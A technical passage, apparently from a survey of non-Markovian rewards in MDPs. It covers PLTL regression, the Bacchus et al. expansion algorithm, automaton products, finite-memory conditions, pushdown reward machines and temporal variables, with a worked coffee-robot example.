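This does not yet show that an optimal π′ gives an optimal π. The NMRDP has many history-dependent policies that don't come from any memoryless policy on expanded states, and one of them might do better. Let ρ be any policy for the NMRDP. An agent in the expanded MDP can imitate ρ by reading off the base states with τ and ignoring the labels, and by the same matching of traces the imitation is worth exactly as much as ρ. But the imitation is a policy in an ordinary MDP, where no history-dependent policy beats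 the best memoryless one. If π′ is optimal, then

Vρ(s₀) ≤ Vπ′(σ(s₀)) = Vπ(s₀)

so no policy for the NMRDP is better than π.

Later work relies on the same argument, which can be checked against the definition. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, state the result for rewards that measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how fully a trace satisfies a formula. They pair each base state with the state of a monitor, a finite machine with registers that hold running minima and maxima. These pairs do not include the registers' contents. For "eventually p", the reward is the highest value that p has reached so far, so two traces with different highest values can end in the same pair, which violates the third condition. The result holds once the state includes the registers' contents.

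The agent can follow π′ without ever observing a label. It knows its first base state, so it looks up σ(s₀) and takes the action that π′ assigns there. When it sees the next base state, only one expanded state fits, and the agent records that as its current state. On the trace ⟨I, C, I, G⟩, the robot goes from "I with no request" to C, to "I with a request outstanding", and to "G with a reward". On ⟨I, I, I, G⟩, it stays in "I with no request" until it reaches "G without a reward". The agent doesn't have to store the trace or write out π as a table of histories.

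### Regression

What should the labels contain? Suppose that we want to know at the next stage whether a formula f is true. By then the agent will have seen one more base state, s, so the label it has now must settle whatever else f depends on. Regression computes this remainder. The regression of f through s, written Regr(f, s), is a formula such that, for every trace ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ with n > 0 and last state s,

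f is true of ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ if and only if Regr(f, s) is true of ⟨s₀, …, sₙ₋₁⟩

For PLTL formulas, a few recursive rules produce it:

- Regr(p, s) for a basic proposition p is ⊤ if p is true in s, and ⊥ otherwise
- Regr(¬f, s) = ¬Regr(f, s)
- Regr(f ∧ g, s) = Regr(f, s) ∧ Regr(g, s)
- Regr(⊖f, s) = f
- Regr(f S g, s) = Regr(g, s) ∨ (Regr(f, s) ∧ (f S g))
- Regr(◆f, s) = Regr(f, s) ∨ ◆f
- Regr(■f, s) = Regr(f, s) ∧ ■f

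The rule for "since" restates the one-step equivalence for that operator. Regressing g and f turns the conditions that they are true now into conditions on the previous stage, and "f S g was true one step ago" is already a condition on that stage. Computing the regression takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

For the coffee robot, write u for ¬G S C, "a request is outstanding", and R for the reward formula G ∧ ⊖u. The rules give:

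| Next base state | Regression of R | Regression of u |
|---|---|---|
| I | ⊥ | u |
| C | ⊥ | ⊤ |
| G | u | ⊥ |

The first column of results shows that the robot will earn the reward at the next stage only if it arrives in G and a request is outstanding now. The second shows that an outstanding request stays outstanding after a move to I, that a move to C creates one, and that a move to G ends it. Regression never produces a formula outside this small collection, so future rewards depend on the past only through u.

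### The three phases

The algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues first chooses, for each base state s, a finite set ls(s) of formulas that might matter there. A label for s joins these formulas with "and", each either as it is or negated, so it fixes the truth value of every formula in the set.

Phase I may choose any sets that meet two requirements. To make the reward computable, every possible label for s must determine every reward formula, meaning that the label implies either the formula or its negation. To make the next label computable, every possible label for s must also determine Regr(g, s′) for each state s′ that can follow s and each g in ls(s′).

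**Phase II** builds the expanded states, beginning with the start states:

1. For each base state s, find the one label that is true of the trace ⟨s⟩. The labelled state is σ(s).
2. Take a labelled state (s, f) whose successors are still missing. For each s′ that can follow s, find the label f′ for s′ such that f implies Regr(f′, s′). Add (s′, f′) if it is new.
3. Give the transition from (s, f) to (s′, f′) under each action the probability Pr(s, a, s′).
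4. Repeat until no labelled state is left to process. The reward in each state is the sum of the numbers attached to the reward formulas that its label implies.

Start states need separate treatment because regression requires a previous stage. For example, ⊖P and ⊖¬P are both false there, which can't happen later.

**Phase III** merges states that didn't need to be separate. It is optional, since a good choice in Phase I can make it unnecessary.

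There is always exactly one f′ in step 2. For each g in ls(s′), the label f implies either Regr(g, s′) or its negation. We include g in f′ in the first case and ¬g in the second. By the rule for negation, f then implies the regression of the whole of f′. Any other label would differ from f′ in the sign of some g, so f would have to imply both Regr(g, s′) and its negation, which is impossible because f is true of at least one real trace.

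Each start label is true of its one-state trace. If a label f is true of a trace and implies Regr(f′, s′), then f′ is true of the trace extended by s′. By induction, every label is true of every trace that leads to it from a start state. Each label also determines whether each reward formula is true, so the expanded reward equals the original one. The other conditions hold by construction, so the algorithm produces an expansion.

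Phase II visits each expanded state once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the expanded MDP. It does no general theorem proving, despite the word "implies". It finds the first label just by evaluating formulas on a trace of length one, and Bacchus and colleagues point out that Phase I can record enough about its regressions to make the later labels quick to find.

### An example with four base states

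Suppose that P and Q are the only propositions, so that there are four base states, and that every base state can follow every other and itself. The agent earns a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago:

R = Q ∧ ⊖⊖P

Regressing R through a state gives ⊖P if Q is true there and ⊥ if Q is false. Regressing ⊖P through any state gives P, and regressing P gives ⊤ or ⊥. Regression produces no other formulas, so each base state gets the set {R, ⊖P, P}, leaving out the constants.

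We build the states starting from a trace that consists only of a state with P true and Q false. Both R and ⊖P are false in this trace. The truth of P is already part of the base state, so the label simplifies to ¬⊖P. If the process stays in the same base state for another step, the label becomes ⊖P, because P was true one step earlier. This base state has no other labels, because R can't be true where Q is false.

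Where Q is true, R has the same truth value as ⊖⊖P, so the label has to record two facts:

| Base state | Facts in the label | Expanded states |
|---|---|---|
| P false, Q false | ⊖P | 2 |
| P true, Q false | ⊖P | 2 |
| P false, Q true | ⊖P and ⊖⊖P | 4 |
| P true, Q true | ⊖P and ⊖⊖P | 4 |

The four base states become twelve. In one transition, the process leaves the state where P and Q are both true and the label is ¬⊖P ∧ ⊖⊖P, and moves to the base state where only Q is true. P was true and ⊖P was false in the state it left, so ⊖P is now true and ⊖⊖P is now false. The next label is therefore ⊖P ∧ ¬⊖⊖P, and its regression, P ∧ ¬⊖P, follows from the state that the process left. A label that recorded only ⊖⊖P would determine the present reward but not the next label.

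The count of twelve expanded states depends on the transitions as well as the formula. Thiébaux and colleagues apply the same reward formula to another process with four base states, in which nothing changes once P is true. If the process gets stuck with P true and Q false, the agent can never earn the reward, so the past no longer matters. The same version of the algorithm produces only six expanded states for this process.

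### All subformulas or the weakest formulas

The simplest choice in Phase I is to put every subformula of every reward formula into every ls(s). This meets the requirements because regression turns a subformula into a Boolean combination of subformulas. If the reward formulas have total length L, there are at most L subformulas, so Phase I takes time proportional to L and each base state gets at most 2ᴸ labels. This bound is usually far too high. For example, the coffee formula G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C) has six distinct subformulas, which gives 64 combinations of truth values, but no base state gets more than two labels because the base state and the logic rule out the others.

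Still, this choice makes unnecessary distinctions. In the example with P and Q, it records whether ⊖⊖P holds even where Q is false, although this can't affect any present or future reward. Every base state then gets four labels, and the expanded MDP has sixteen states instead of twelve.

Phase III can remove the surplus with a variant of the standard algorithm for minimising finite automata. It first groups expanded states that have the same base state and the same reward. It splits a group whenever two members move to different groups on the same next base state, and stops when no such pair is left. Each remaining group becomes one state. Here the states with Q false that differ only in ⊖⊖P stay together, which reduces the sixteen states to twelve. The algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the unminimised MDP, so it is practical whenever that MDP is small enough to build.

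Alternatively, Phase I can compute which formulas are needed, as in the two hand calculations above. It starts with only the reward formulas in each set ls(s). Whenever s′ can follow s, it adds to ls(s) the regressions through s′ of every formula in ls(s′), skipping any that are equivalent to a formula already in ls(s). It repeats this until no new formulas appear. Bacchus and colleagues call these formulas weaker because they constrain the past no more than the rewards require.

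For many natural rewards, this ends quickly with small sets. In the worst case, however, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the reward formulas, and the label sets can grow double-exponentially. Regression produces Boolean combinations of subformulas. With n subformulas there are 2ⁿ patterns of truth values, and a combination may be true or false on each pattern, so there can be up to 2^(2ⁿ) non-equivalent formulas, or more than four billion for n = 5. Thiébaux and colleagues describe the worst case as exponential, but this count allows double-exponential growth. Bacchus and colleagues suggest trying the weaker formulas first and going back to all subformulas for any reward formula that causes trouble.

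This extra work was meant to produce an expanded MDP with as few states as possible without Phase III, but it does not always do so. Thiébaux and colleagues show that an expansion is minimal if and only if every state in it is reachable and no two states have both the same base state and the same rewards for every feasible continuation. Suppose that ⊖coffee and ⊖mail each earn 5. A trace that makes only the first true and a trace that makes only the second true earn the same amount now, and the difference does not affect later rewards. But Phase I requires the label to determine each reward formula separately, so the two traces lead to different expanded states.

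Thiébaux and colleagues tested this with n formulas of the form ⊖pᵢ, all with the same reward. In all but one of their hand-built domains, the weaker formulas made the MDP larger than the NMRDP by a factor that grew linearly with n, while their own method made it larger by a factor of at most 3. A designer can avoid the extra states by writing one formula for each possible number of true pᵢ, from 1 to n, and attaching the total reward for that number. But each formula has to list every combination with that many true propositions, so the specification becomes exponentially long. Phase III looks like the better remedy, because it compares reward amounts regardless of which formulas they come from.

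### Growth that no method can avoid

Even the smallest expansion can be exponentially larger than the original model. The standard example is the reward formula ⊖ⁿP, which means "P was true n steps ago". Suppose again that every base state can follow every other. If two traces end in the same base state but differ in whether P was true j steps ago, for some j between 1 and n, then extending both by the same n − j states puts that difference exactly n steps back. One extended trace earns the reward and the other doesn't, so no expanded state can represent both original traces.

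Each pattern of P over the last n steps therefore needs its own label, and there are 2ⁿ patterns. Although the formula takes up less than a line, each base state needs 1,024 copies when n = 10 and more than a million when n = 20.

A small change in the task can greatly change the number of states needed. If the agent is rewarded when P was true at *some* point in the last n steps, the state only needs to record how long ago P was last true, up to n. That takes at most n + 1 labels for each base state, or 11 instead of 1,024 when n = 10. Thiébaux and colleagues calculated the smallest expansion for several rewards in fully connected processes. Rewarding the first time that n propositions are all true multiplies the number of states by a constant. Rewarding a fixed sequence of n propositions from the start multiplies it by a factor of order n, and rewarding the agent if all n were true n steps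 ago multiplies it by a factor of order 2ⁿ.

The version with all subformulas can do exponential work even when the agent needs no memory, so Bacchus and colleagues were too optimistic in concluding that such work generally arises exactly when the agent needs to store a lot of history. Take the reward formula Q ∧ ⊖ⁿP in a process where Q can never become true. The agent never earns a reward, so it has no history to track. But the subformulas include ⊖P, ⊖⊖P and so on up to ⊖ⁿP, so Phase II still creates up to 2ⁿ labels for each base state before Phase III can merge them. With the weaker formulas, every regression of the reward formula is ⊥ and each base state keeps a single label.

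### The coffee robot with its missing bit

The coffee robot needs very little of this machinery. Phase I with the weaker formulas gives the set {R, u} for each base state, again leaving out the constants. Phase II starts from I with no request outstanding, from C, and from a G that earned nothing. A failed delivery from C leads to a new state, I with a request outstanding, and a successful one leads to a G that earned the reward. After that nothing new appears, so the three base states have become five. (With all subformulas there are six, because C splits according to whether a request was already outstanding when the new one arrived. Phase III merges the two copies.)

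Write x for the value of I with no request outstanding and y for its value with one. Both actions have the same effects in every base state, so C is also worth y. A G without a reward is worth x, since the robot then faces the same future as in I with no request, and a G with a reward is worth 10 + x. The natural policy waits when there is no request and delivers when there is one:

x = 0.9 · (0.2y + 0.8x)

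y = 0.9 · (0.5 · (10 + x) + 0.5y)

The first equation is the same as for the best memoryless policy. In the second, only the last term has changed, from 0.5x to 0.5y, because the robot still knows about the request after a failed delivery.

The first equation simplifies to 0.28x = 0.18y, or y ≈ 1.556x, and the second to 0.55y = 4.5 + 0.45x. Substituting gives 0.4056x ≈ 4.5, so x ≈ 11.10 and y ≈ 17.26.

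A different calculation confirms these numbers. If an event happens at each step with probability p, a reward of 1 when it first happens is worth 0.9p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p)) now. This is about 0.643 for a request (p = 0.2) and about 0.818 for a successful delivery (p = 0.5). So y ≈ 0.818 · (10 + 11.10) ≈ 17.26 and x ≈ 0.643 · 17.26 ≈ 11.10.

To show that the policy is optimal, we check that no single change of action improves it. Delivering with no request outstanding is worth 0.9x ≈ 9.99, less than 11.10. Waiting with a request outstanding is worth 0.9y ≈ 15.53, less than 17.26. The values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation of the expanded MDP:

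| Expanded state | Reward | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, no request outstanding | 0 | wait | 11.10 |
| I, request outstanding | 0 | deliver | 17.26 |
| C | 0 | deliver | 17.26 |
| G, with a reward | 10 | wait | 21.10 |
| G, without a reward | 0 | wait | 11.10 |

By the value-preservation result, 11.10 is also the most that any history-dependent policy can earn from I in the original NMRDP. The best deterministic memoryless policy earns 6.86, and delivering at random in I raised that only to 7.42. Adding one bit of memory raises the deterministic policy's value by about 62%. The robot uses the bit only in I, where it waits or delivers depending on what has happened before.

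If the designer changes the formula, the algorithm works out the new memory. Suppose that the robot should earn the reward only for the first delivery after a request, and only within k steps of the latest request:

G ∧ ◆ₖC ∧ ⊖(¬G S C)

In I, the robot now has to know how many steps ago the latest request came, until it is too late to answer it in time. The smallest expansion has k + 3 states, and solving it as before gives:

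| Deadline | Expanded states | Value from I |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 6.86 |
| 2 steps | 5 | 9.31 |
| 3 steps | 6 | 10.32 |
| none | 5 | 11.10 |

With a one-step deadline, the optimal value equals that of the best deterministic memoryless policy in the original task. That policy delivers only in C, so it never attempts a delivery that would miss the deadline.

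## Automata constructions and which rewards need only finite memory

The 1996 algorithm uses regression to label each base state. In 2018, Brafman and colleagues instead turned each reward formula into an automaton that reads the trace, and paired the base state with the current states of all the automata. The automaton states serve as memory, which can be built from the formulas without using the MDP. One can then use automata theory to determine which rewards need only finite memory.

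### From a formula to an automaton

The construction has four steps:

1. Turn the LDLf formula into a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA). An NFA can have several possible next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a trace if some series of choices ends in an accepting state.
2. Turn the NFA into a DFA. Each DFA state is the set of all states that the NFA could be in after the same trace.
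3. Minimise the DFA by merging states that accept the same continuations.
4. Take the product of the base states and the automaton states.

Step 1 relies on progression, which rewrites a future formula, after one more state of the trace, into what the rest must still satisfy. For a formula ⟨ρ⟩f, the rules follow the structure of ρ:

- ⟨φ⟩f, with φ propositional, becomes f if φ is true in the new state, and false otherwise
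- ⟨ρ₁; ρ₂⟩f progresses in the same way as ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩f
- ⟨ρ₁ + ρ₂⟩f becomes the progression of ⟨ρ₁⟩f or that of ⟨ρ₂⟩f
- ⟨ρ∗⟩f becomes the progression of f or that of ⟨ρ⟩⟨ρ∗⟩f

A marker keeps the last rule from looping forever when ρ reads no symbol. Each "or" gives the NFA a choice of next state. Formulas joined by "and" stay together, so an NFA state is a set of formulas, all of which the rest of the trace must satisfy. The state is accepting if all its formulas are true when nothing is left to read.

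### Permission before each entry

One of Brafman and colleagues' examples is a robot that needs permission before it enters a restricted area. Let p be true when the robot receives permission and r when it enters. Their formula is

⟨((¬r)∗; p; (¬r)∗; r)∗; (¬r)∗⟩end

Progression of the whole formula, A, produces only one other requirement that matters, B = ⟨(¬r)∗; r⟩A, which means the robot still has to make an entry and A has to hold after that. From A, a step without an entry leads back to A, and a step with permission can also lead to B. From B, a step without an entry leads back to B, and an entry leads to A. A is the only accepting state.

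Collecting the possible NFA states after each trace gives the DFA:

| DFA state | Accepting | Neither | Permission only | Entry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A}: no permission | yes | {A} | {A, B} | ∅ | {B} |
| {A, B}: permission held | yes | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A} | {A, B} |
| ∅: violated | no | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| {B} | no | {B} | {B} | {A} | {A} |

This DFA is already minimal, because one more entry keeps the formula true after {A, B} but not after {A}, and makes it true after {B} but not after ∅. If the formula carries a reward of 1, the robot earns 1 at every stage until its first entry without permission. Each entry uses up the permission, and a second permission before the entry has no effect.

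The formula has a flaw, which is visible in the state {B}. The robot reaches {B} if it has no permission and receives one at the same step as it enters. The formula is then false, but a second entry makes it true again, even without a new permission, because the earlier step counts only as a permission. If permission and entry never coincide, {B} never occurs and three states are enough. Replacing p with p ∧ ¬r has the same effect. The formula also works only if r marks the moment of entry. If r meant "inside the area", the robot would need a new permission for every step it spent there.

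### The product, and whether it is minimal

With m reward formulas, a state of the expanded MDP is a tuple (q₁, …, qₘ, s) of automaton states and a base state. The base state changes with its original transition probabilities, each automaton follows its own transition function, and the reward is the sum of the reward values of the formulas whose automata accept. This MDP meets the three conditions for an expansion, so an optimal policy for it is optimal for the NMRDP.

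Brafman and colleagues' theorem is that the expanded MDP is minimal if every automaton is minimal. The coffee robot is a counterexample if "minimal" means having the fewest possible states. The minimal DFA for its formula, ⟨true∗; C; (¬G)∗; G⟩end, has three states: no request outstanding, a request outstanding, and a request just answered. In the 2018 construction, an automaton reads a base state only when the process leaves it, and all nine pairs of a base state and an automaton state are reachable. But the 1996 algorithm needed only five states. Some of the nine are redundant. For example, the product has three copies of C, although the automaton moves to "outstanding" from each of them.

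The construction in *Regular Decision Processes* advances the automata as soon as the process reaches a new base state. If the automata also read the first base state at the start, the coffee robot's product has only the five states it needs.

This change of timing doesn't make every product minimal. The 2018 proof shows that any two different combinations of automaton states disagree about the truth of at least one formula after some sequence of symbols. It doesn't ask whether the process can produce that sequence, whether it can reach both combinations, or whether the disagreement changes the total reward. Each omission can leave unnecessary states:

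- Suppose that the permission robot ends its shift at a charger and never leaves it. The product still distinguishes a robot at the charger with permission from one without, although their future rewards are the same.
- If "a delivery has occurred" earns 2 and "no delivery has occurred" earns 1, each formula has a two-state automaton, but only two of the four combinations can ever arise.
- Like the 1996 labels, the product keeps ⊖coffee and ⊖mail apart even if both earn the same amount.

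Brafman and colleagues acknowledge the last problem. They say their theorem applies when the accepting states of different formulas must stay distinct, and that further minimisation may be possible otherwise.

Considering only feasible traces also affects whether the automaton is unique. A regular language has exactly one minimal DFA, apart from the names of its states. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several reward machines, automata that output the reward, can encode the reward function of the same MDP because they may differ on sequences that the MDP does not permit.

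The other claim is that the construction is compositional. To add a reward formula, a designer builds and minimises one new automaton and adds it to the product, leaving the existing automata unchanged. The result is always a correct expansion, but it is minimal only in the theorem's sense. To get the fewest states, we can minimise each automaton, generate only the reachable combinations, and then merge equivalent states as in Phase III of the 1996 algorithm. The first step usually takes little computation because, as Brafman and colleagues point out, reward formulas are typically much smaller than the MDP.

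### How large the automata get

For an LTLf or LDLf formula, the NFA can be exponentially larger than the formula, and the DFA can be exponentially larger than the NFA. A PLTL formula avoids one of these exponentials because its automaton only needs to store the truth values of the formula's n subformulas, which form at most 2ⁿ patterns. The simplest version of the 1996 algorithm stores the same information. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) and *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) both report this difference between double and single exponential growth.

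An example shows where the double exponential comes from. A robot hears a series of order numbers, each n bits long, then a marker and one final number. It earns a reward if the final number is one it heard earlier. Let b be the current bit, and let "start" be true just before each of the earlier numbers. The LTLf formula is

◇(mark ∧ ○ⁿlast) ∧ ◇(start ∧ ⋀ᵢ (○ⁱb ↔ ◇(mark ∧ ○ⁱb)))

where ○ⁱ means i copies of ○, and ⋀ᵢ joins the conditions for i = 1 to n with "and". Its length grows only as n². Any DFA for it has to remember the set of numbers heard so far, because if two sets differ, the marker followed by a number in only one of them earns the reward in one case and not in the other. There are 2ⁿ possible numbers and so 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets, which is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

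Writing the same reward in PLTL doesn't avoid this, because the DFA still needs 2^(2ⁿ) states. A PLTL formula's DFA is at most exponential in the formula's length, so the formula must have a length of order 2ⁿ or more. This fits the result in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* that translating between LTLf and pure-past LTL causes at least an exponential blowup in the worst case.

Such growth seems to be rare in practice. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2020) tested 1,000 randomly combined LTLf formulas and several families of games, comparing the minimal DFA for each formula with the one for its mirror image in past operators. The mirror image's DFA has an exponentially smaller worst-case bound, but it was often about as large as the ordinary one, or larger. This suggests that the better bound is a weak reason to prefer past formulas. It doesn't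 show that past and future versions of the same reward have automata of different sizes, since equivalent formulas have the same minimal DFA. *DeepDFA* (2026) also describes the automata as often quite small in practice.

*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) compared building a DFA with progressing the formula along the trace, on 4,471 pairs of formulas and traces. Progression was faster once formulas exceeded a size of about 1,000, but the reward formulas in the 1996 catalogue have perhaps ten or twenty symbols. For these, the size of the product is more likely to be the problem, since twelve unrelated formulas with three automaton states each can multiply the number of base states by 3¹² = 531,441.

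### When finite memory is enough

Every formula in these logics can be translated into a finite automaton, so every reward specified with finitely many formulas has a finite expansion. For an arbitrary reward function on traces, we need a test that doesn't depend on a logic.

Call two traces equivalent if they end in the same base state and every feasible continuation, including the empty one, earns the same reward after both. The agent may treat two traces as the same memory state exactly when they are equivalent. Therefore:

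**A reward function on the traces of a finite MDP has a finite expansion if and only if its traces fall into finitely many equivalence classes.**

One direction follows from the definition of an expansion. If two traces lead to the same expanded state, every continuation yields the same reward after both, so the traces are equivalent. So there are at most as many equivalence classes as expanded states.

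For the other direction, we use the classes as expanded states. Two equivalent traces remain equivalent when the same base state s is appended to both, because any continuation of the longer traces is a continuation of the original ones that begins with s. The current class and the next base state therefore determine the next class. The class also determines the current reward, because equivalence covers the empty continuation. This expansion is the smallest possible.

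John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the corresponding theorem for regular languages in the 1950s. In their theorem, a continuation can be any string, and the outcome is whether the automaton accepts. If continuations are restricted to those feasible in a particular process, the theorem becomes a statement about a reward in that process.

The earlier example of a reward that is not regular, for having served exactly as many cups as were requested, fails this test. Consider the coffee robot's traces that start in I and then have k requests in a row:

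⟨I, C⟩, ⟨I, C, C⟩, ⟨I, C, C, C⟩, …

The traces in this list all end in C. For any two of them, with k and m requests where m ≠ k, a continuation of k deliveries earns the reward after the first but not after the second, so the two traces are not equivalent. There are therefore infinitely many equivalence classes, and no finite expansion exists.

The same reward can need only finite memory in another office. If the office accepts no new request while five are outstanding, and the robot can deliver only when a request is outstanding, the difference between the two counts is always between 0 and 5, so six memory values are enough. The set of all strings with equal counts is still not regular, but this process can produce only some of those strings.

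A reward with infinitely many possible values, such as the number of deliveries so far, has no finite expansion either, because each expanded state has only one reward. A reward equal to the highest value that some quantity determined by the base state has reached so far does have a finite expansion, because the quantity can take only finitely many values when the set of base states is finite.

### Adding a stack

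*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the automaton. The stack is a list of symbols that can grow without limit, but the automaton can read and change it only at the top. At each step, the automaton's state, the input symbol and the top of the stack determine the next state, the symbols that replace the top one, and the reward. These machines can reward any behaviour that a deterministic context-free language describes. The class of deterministic context-free languages strictly contains the regular languages.

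To compare the coffee counts, the machine adds a token for each request and removes one for each delivery. If deliveries outnumber requests, it stacks tokens of a different kind. The counts are equal exactly when no tokens are left.

The expanded state now includes the whole stack, so there are infinitely many expanded states. Varricchione and colleagues note that value iteration still converges in principle, because the rewards are bounded and discounting shrinks the error each round, but an agent can't store a table with infinitely many rows. In episodes of n steps, the number of possible stacks can grow exponentially with n if the stack uses at least two symbols, but for the language of zeros followed by an equal number of ones, it grows only linearly.

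The main example is a robot that has to find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. The stack stores the moves made so far. With four directions, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of 20 moves, but on the way back the robot needs only the top symbol to choose its next move. For each location and machine state, a policy based on only the top symbol has to distinguish five cases, one for each direction and one for the empty stack. In the experiments, an agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells, while an agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5×5 maze.

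Varricchione and colleagues also prove that an agent that sees only the top k stack symbols can still act optimally if, after value iteration with the full stack, all states that differ only below those symbols have the same values and the same optimal actions. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For example, in the maze with discounting, a longer way back lowers a state's value without changing the best move.

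Suppose the robot earns a reward only if the numbers of requests, deliveries and payments are all equal. No pushdown machine can check this with its stack, but a machine with two counters can. Bester and colleagues proposed such machines in 2024 as counting reward automata. With two or more counters they are as powerful as a Turing machine, but storing a path in the counters requires enormous values. In the treasure maze, agents trained with such an automaton succeeded in no version larger than 5×5.

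### Cutting off the distant future

Discounting offers another way to deal with a reward that has no finite expansion. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent ignores every reward from stage H onwards. The ignored rewards are worth at most

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ / (1 − γ)

A policy that is optimal for the first H stages is therefore within this amount of the best possible value, because no other policy earns more in those stages and what it earns later can't be negative.

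For γ = 0.9 and an error of at most 0.1, we need 0.9ᴴ ≤ 0.01, so H = 44. For γ = 0.99 and the same error, H = 688. Only finitely many traces are shorter than H, and any finite set of traces is regular, so every bounded, discounted reward on a finite MDP can be approximated to any desired accuracy with finite memory. *Regular Decision Processes* uses the same idea to show that an RDP can approximate any discounted POMDP.

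The bound guarantees that a finite model exists, but the model may be too large to solve. A tree that stores every trace separately, with only two branches per step, has 2⁴⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³ leaves after 44 steps.

Knowing what the reward depends on can make the approximation far smaller. Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 whenever its two counts are equal. The approximation can store the difference between them while it stays between −21 and 21, and move to an "overflow" state, where the robot never earns anything again, if it leaves this range. The difference can't reach 22 before stage 22 or return to 0 before stage 44, so the approximation is wrong only about rewards from stage 44 onwards, which are worth at most 0.097. It needs 44 memory states instead of 1.8 × 10¹³ leaves.

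### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markovian reward function can express. A task can be, for example, a set of acceptable policies, which the reward must make optimal while making all other policies worse. This result seems to conflict with the discussion above, but its proofs fix a finite set of states and do not allow the reward to depend on history. Whether added memory helps depends on the case.

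Suppose the task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. Going left everywhere and going up everywhere are both acceptable, but going left in some cells and up in others is not. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) explains that a Markovian reward fails here because if two policies are optimal, so is any policy that mixes their actions. Adding the previous action to the state solves the problem, since the reward can then include a penalty of 1 for every change of direction. The four acceptable policies get a total reward of 0, and any policy that actually changes direction gets less.

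Memory also helps when the agent has two available actions and must choose a different one in each of two states. Any Markovian reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action in both states. If the state records the action last taken in each of the two states, the designer can penalise equal choices. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes an ordering of policies that reward machines can produce but Markovian rewards cannot.

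Adding memory to the reward doesn't help in another of Abel and colleagues' cases, where two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same traces, so any reward that depends on the trace gives them the same value. For the same reason, the penalty for changing direction gives the same value to "go left everywhere" and to a policy that goes left in every cell it visits and up in the cells it never visits.

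Even with memory, a reward cannot make a random policy the only optimal one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The value of a random policy is an average over the values of deterministic policies, which may depend on history, so some deterministic policy must do at least as well.

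## Planning without building the whole expanded model

The 1996 algorithm and the automaton product both write out the expanded MDP state by state. This can be impractical even before any memory is added, because planners usually describe a world by a set of propositions, and n propositions give 2ⁿ base states, which is more than a billion for n = 30. A planner can avoid listing every state by representing the memory as a few extra variables and never enumerating their combinations, or by building an expanded state only when a search reaches it.

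### Temporal variables

Bacchus and colleagues took the first route in 1997. They start from a model made of decision trees. For each action and each proposition, a tree gives the probability that the proposition will be true at the next stage, and another tree gives the reward. The coffee robot's model needs only the propositions C and G, and its action trees have no tests. After "wait", C is true with probability 0.2 and G is false. After "deliver", G is true with probability 0.5 and C is false.

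If the reward depends on the past, its tree contains a test on a PLTL formula. The method replaces this test with tests on added Boolean variables, called temporal variables, each of which tracks whether some PLTL formula is true. Write P for the original propositions and T for the temporal variables. The set T has to meet two conditions:

- T is *sufficient* for a formula f if f ≡ b(T, P) for some Boolean function b. The present values of the variables then determine whether f is true now.
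- T is *dynamically closed* if, for every t in T, there is a Boolean function bₜ with t ≡ ⊖bₜ(T, P). The values one step earlier then determine the value of t now.

Suppose the robot earns a reward for a delivery exactly two steps after a request, written G ∧ ⊖⊖C. The set {⊖⊖C} is sufficient, since the reward is due when G and ⊖⊖C are both true. But it is not dynamically closed, because the next value of ⊖⊖C is the present value of ⊖C, which the model doesn't store. The set {⊖C} is dynamically closed, because its next value is the present value of C, but it is not sufficient. The set {⊖C, ⊖⊖C} meets both conditions.

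A simple recipe always produces a suitable set. Take every subformula whose main operator is temporal, and put ⊖ in front of it unless it already begins with ⊖. The original coffee formula, G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C), has two such subformulas, ⊖(¬G S C) and ¬G S C, and the recipe turns both into the same variable:

t = ⊖(¬G S C)

It means that a request was outstanding one step ago. The robot earns 10 when G ∧ t is true, and the one-step equivalence for "since" gives the update:

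next t = C ∨ (¬G ∧ t)

Without the added ⊖, the variable ¬G S C would depend on whether C is true at the same stage, but the trees compute each new value from the values one step earlier. The ⊖ also makes initialisation easy, because every temporal variable is false in the first state and from then on is true exactly when its formula is.

The conversion adds at most one variable for each temporal operator and takes time proportional to the total size of the trees times the total length of the formulas. It also works unchanged when an action's effects depend on history, since tests in action trees can be replaced in the same way as those in the reward tree.

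However, the conversion is not designed to keep the number of expanded states small. Every base state gets the same variables, even where some are unnecessary. For the coffee robot, this gives the same six states as the 1996 labels with all subformulas, one more than the smallest expansion. Bacchus and colleagues accepted this because the planner they had in mind never lists the combinations of variable values.

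### Ignoring memory that the policy does not need

Structured policy construction performs dynamic programming on trees. The leaves are actions in the policy tree and numbers in the value function tree. A variable appears in a tree only where it affects which action or number is reached.

We can follow the first round for the coffee robot. The initial value tree is the reward tree, which gives 10 if G and t are both true and 0 otherwise. Waiting never leads to G, so its expected future reward is 0 everywhere and its tree has no tests. Delivering leads to G with probability 0.5, and that G earns a reward if the next value of t is true. It is therefore worth

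0.9 · 0.5 · 10 = 4.5 if C ∨ (¬G ∧ t), and 0 otherwise.

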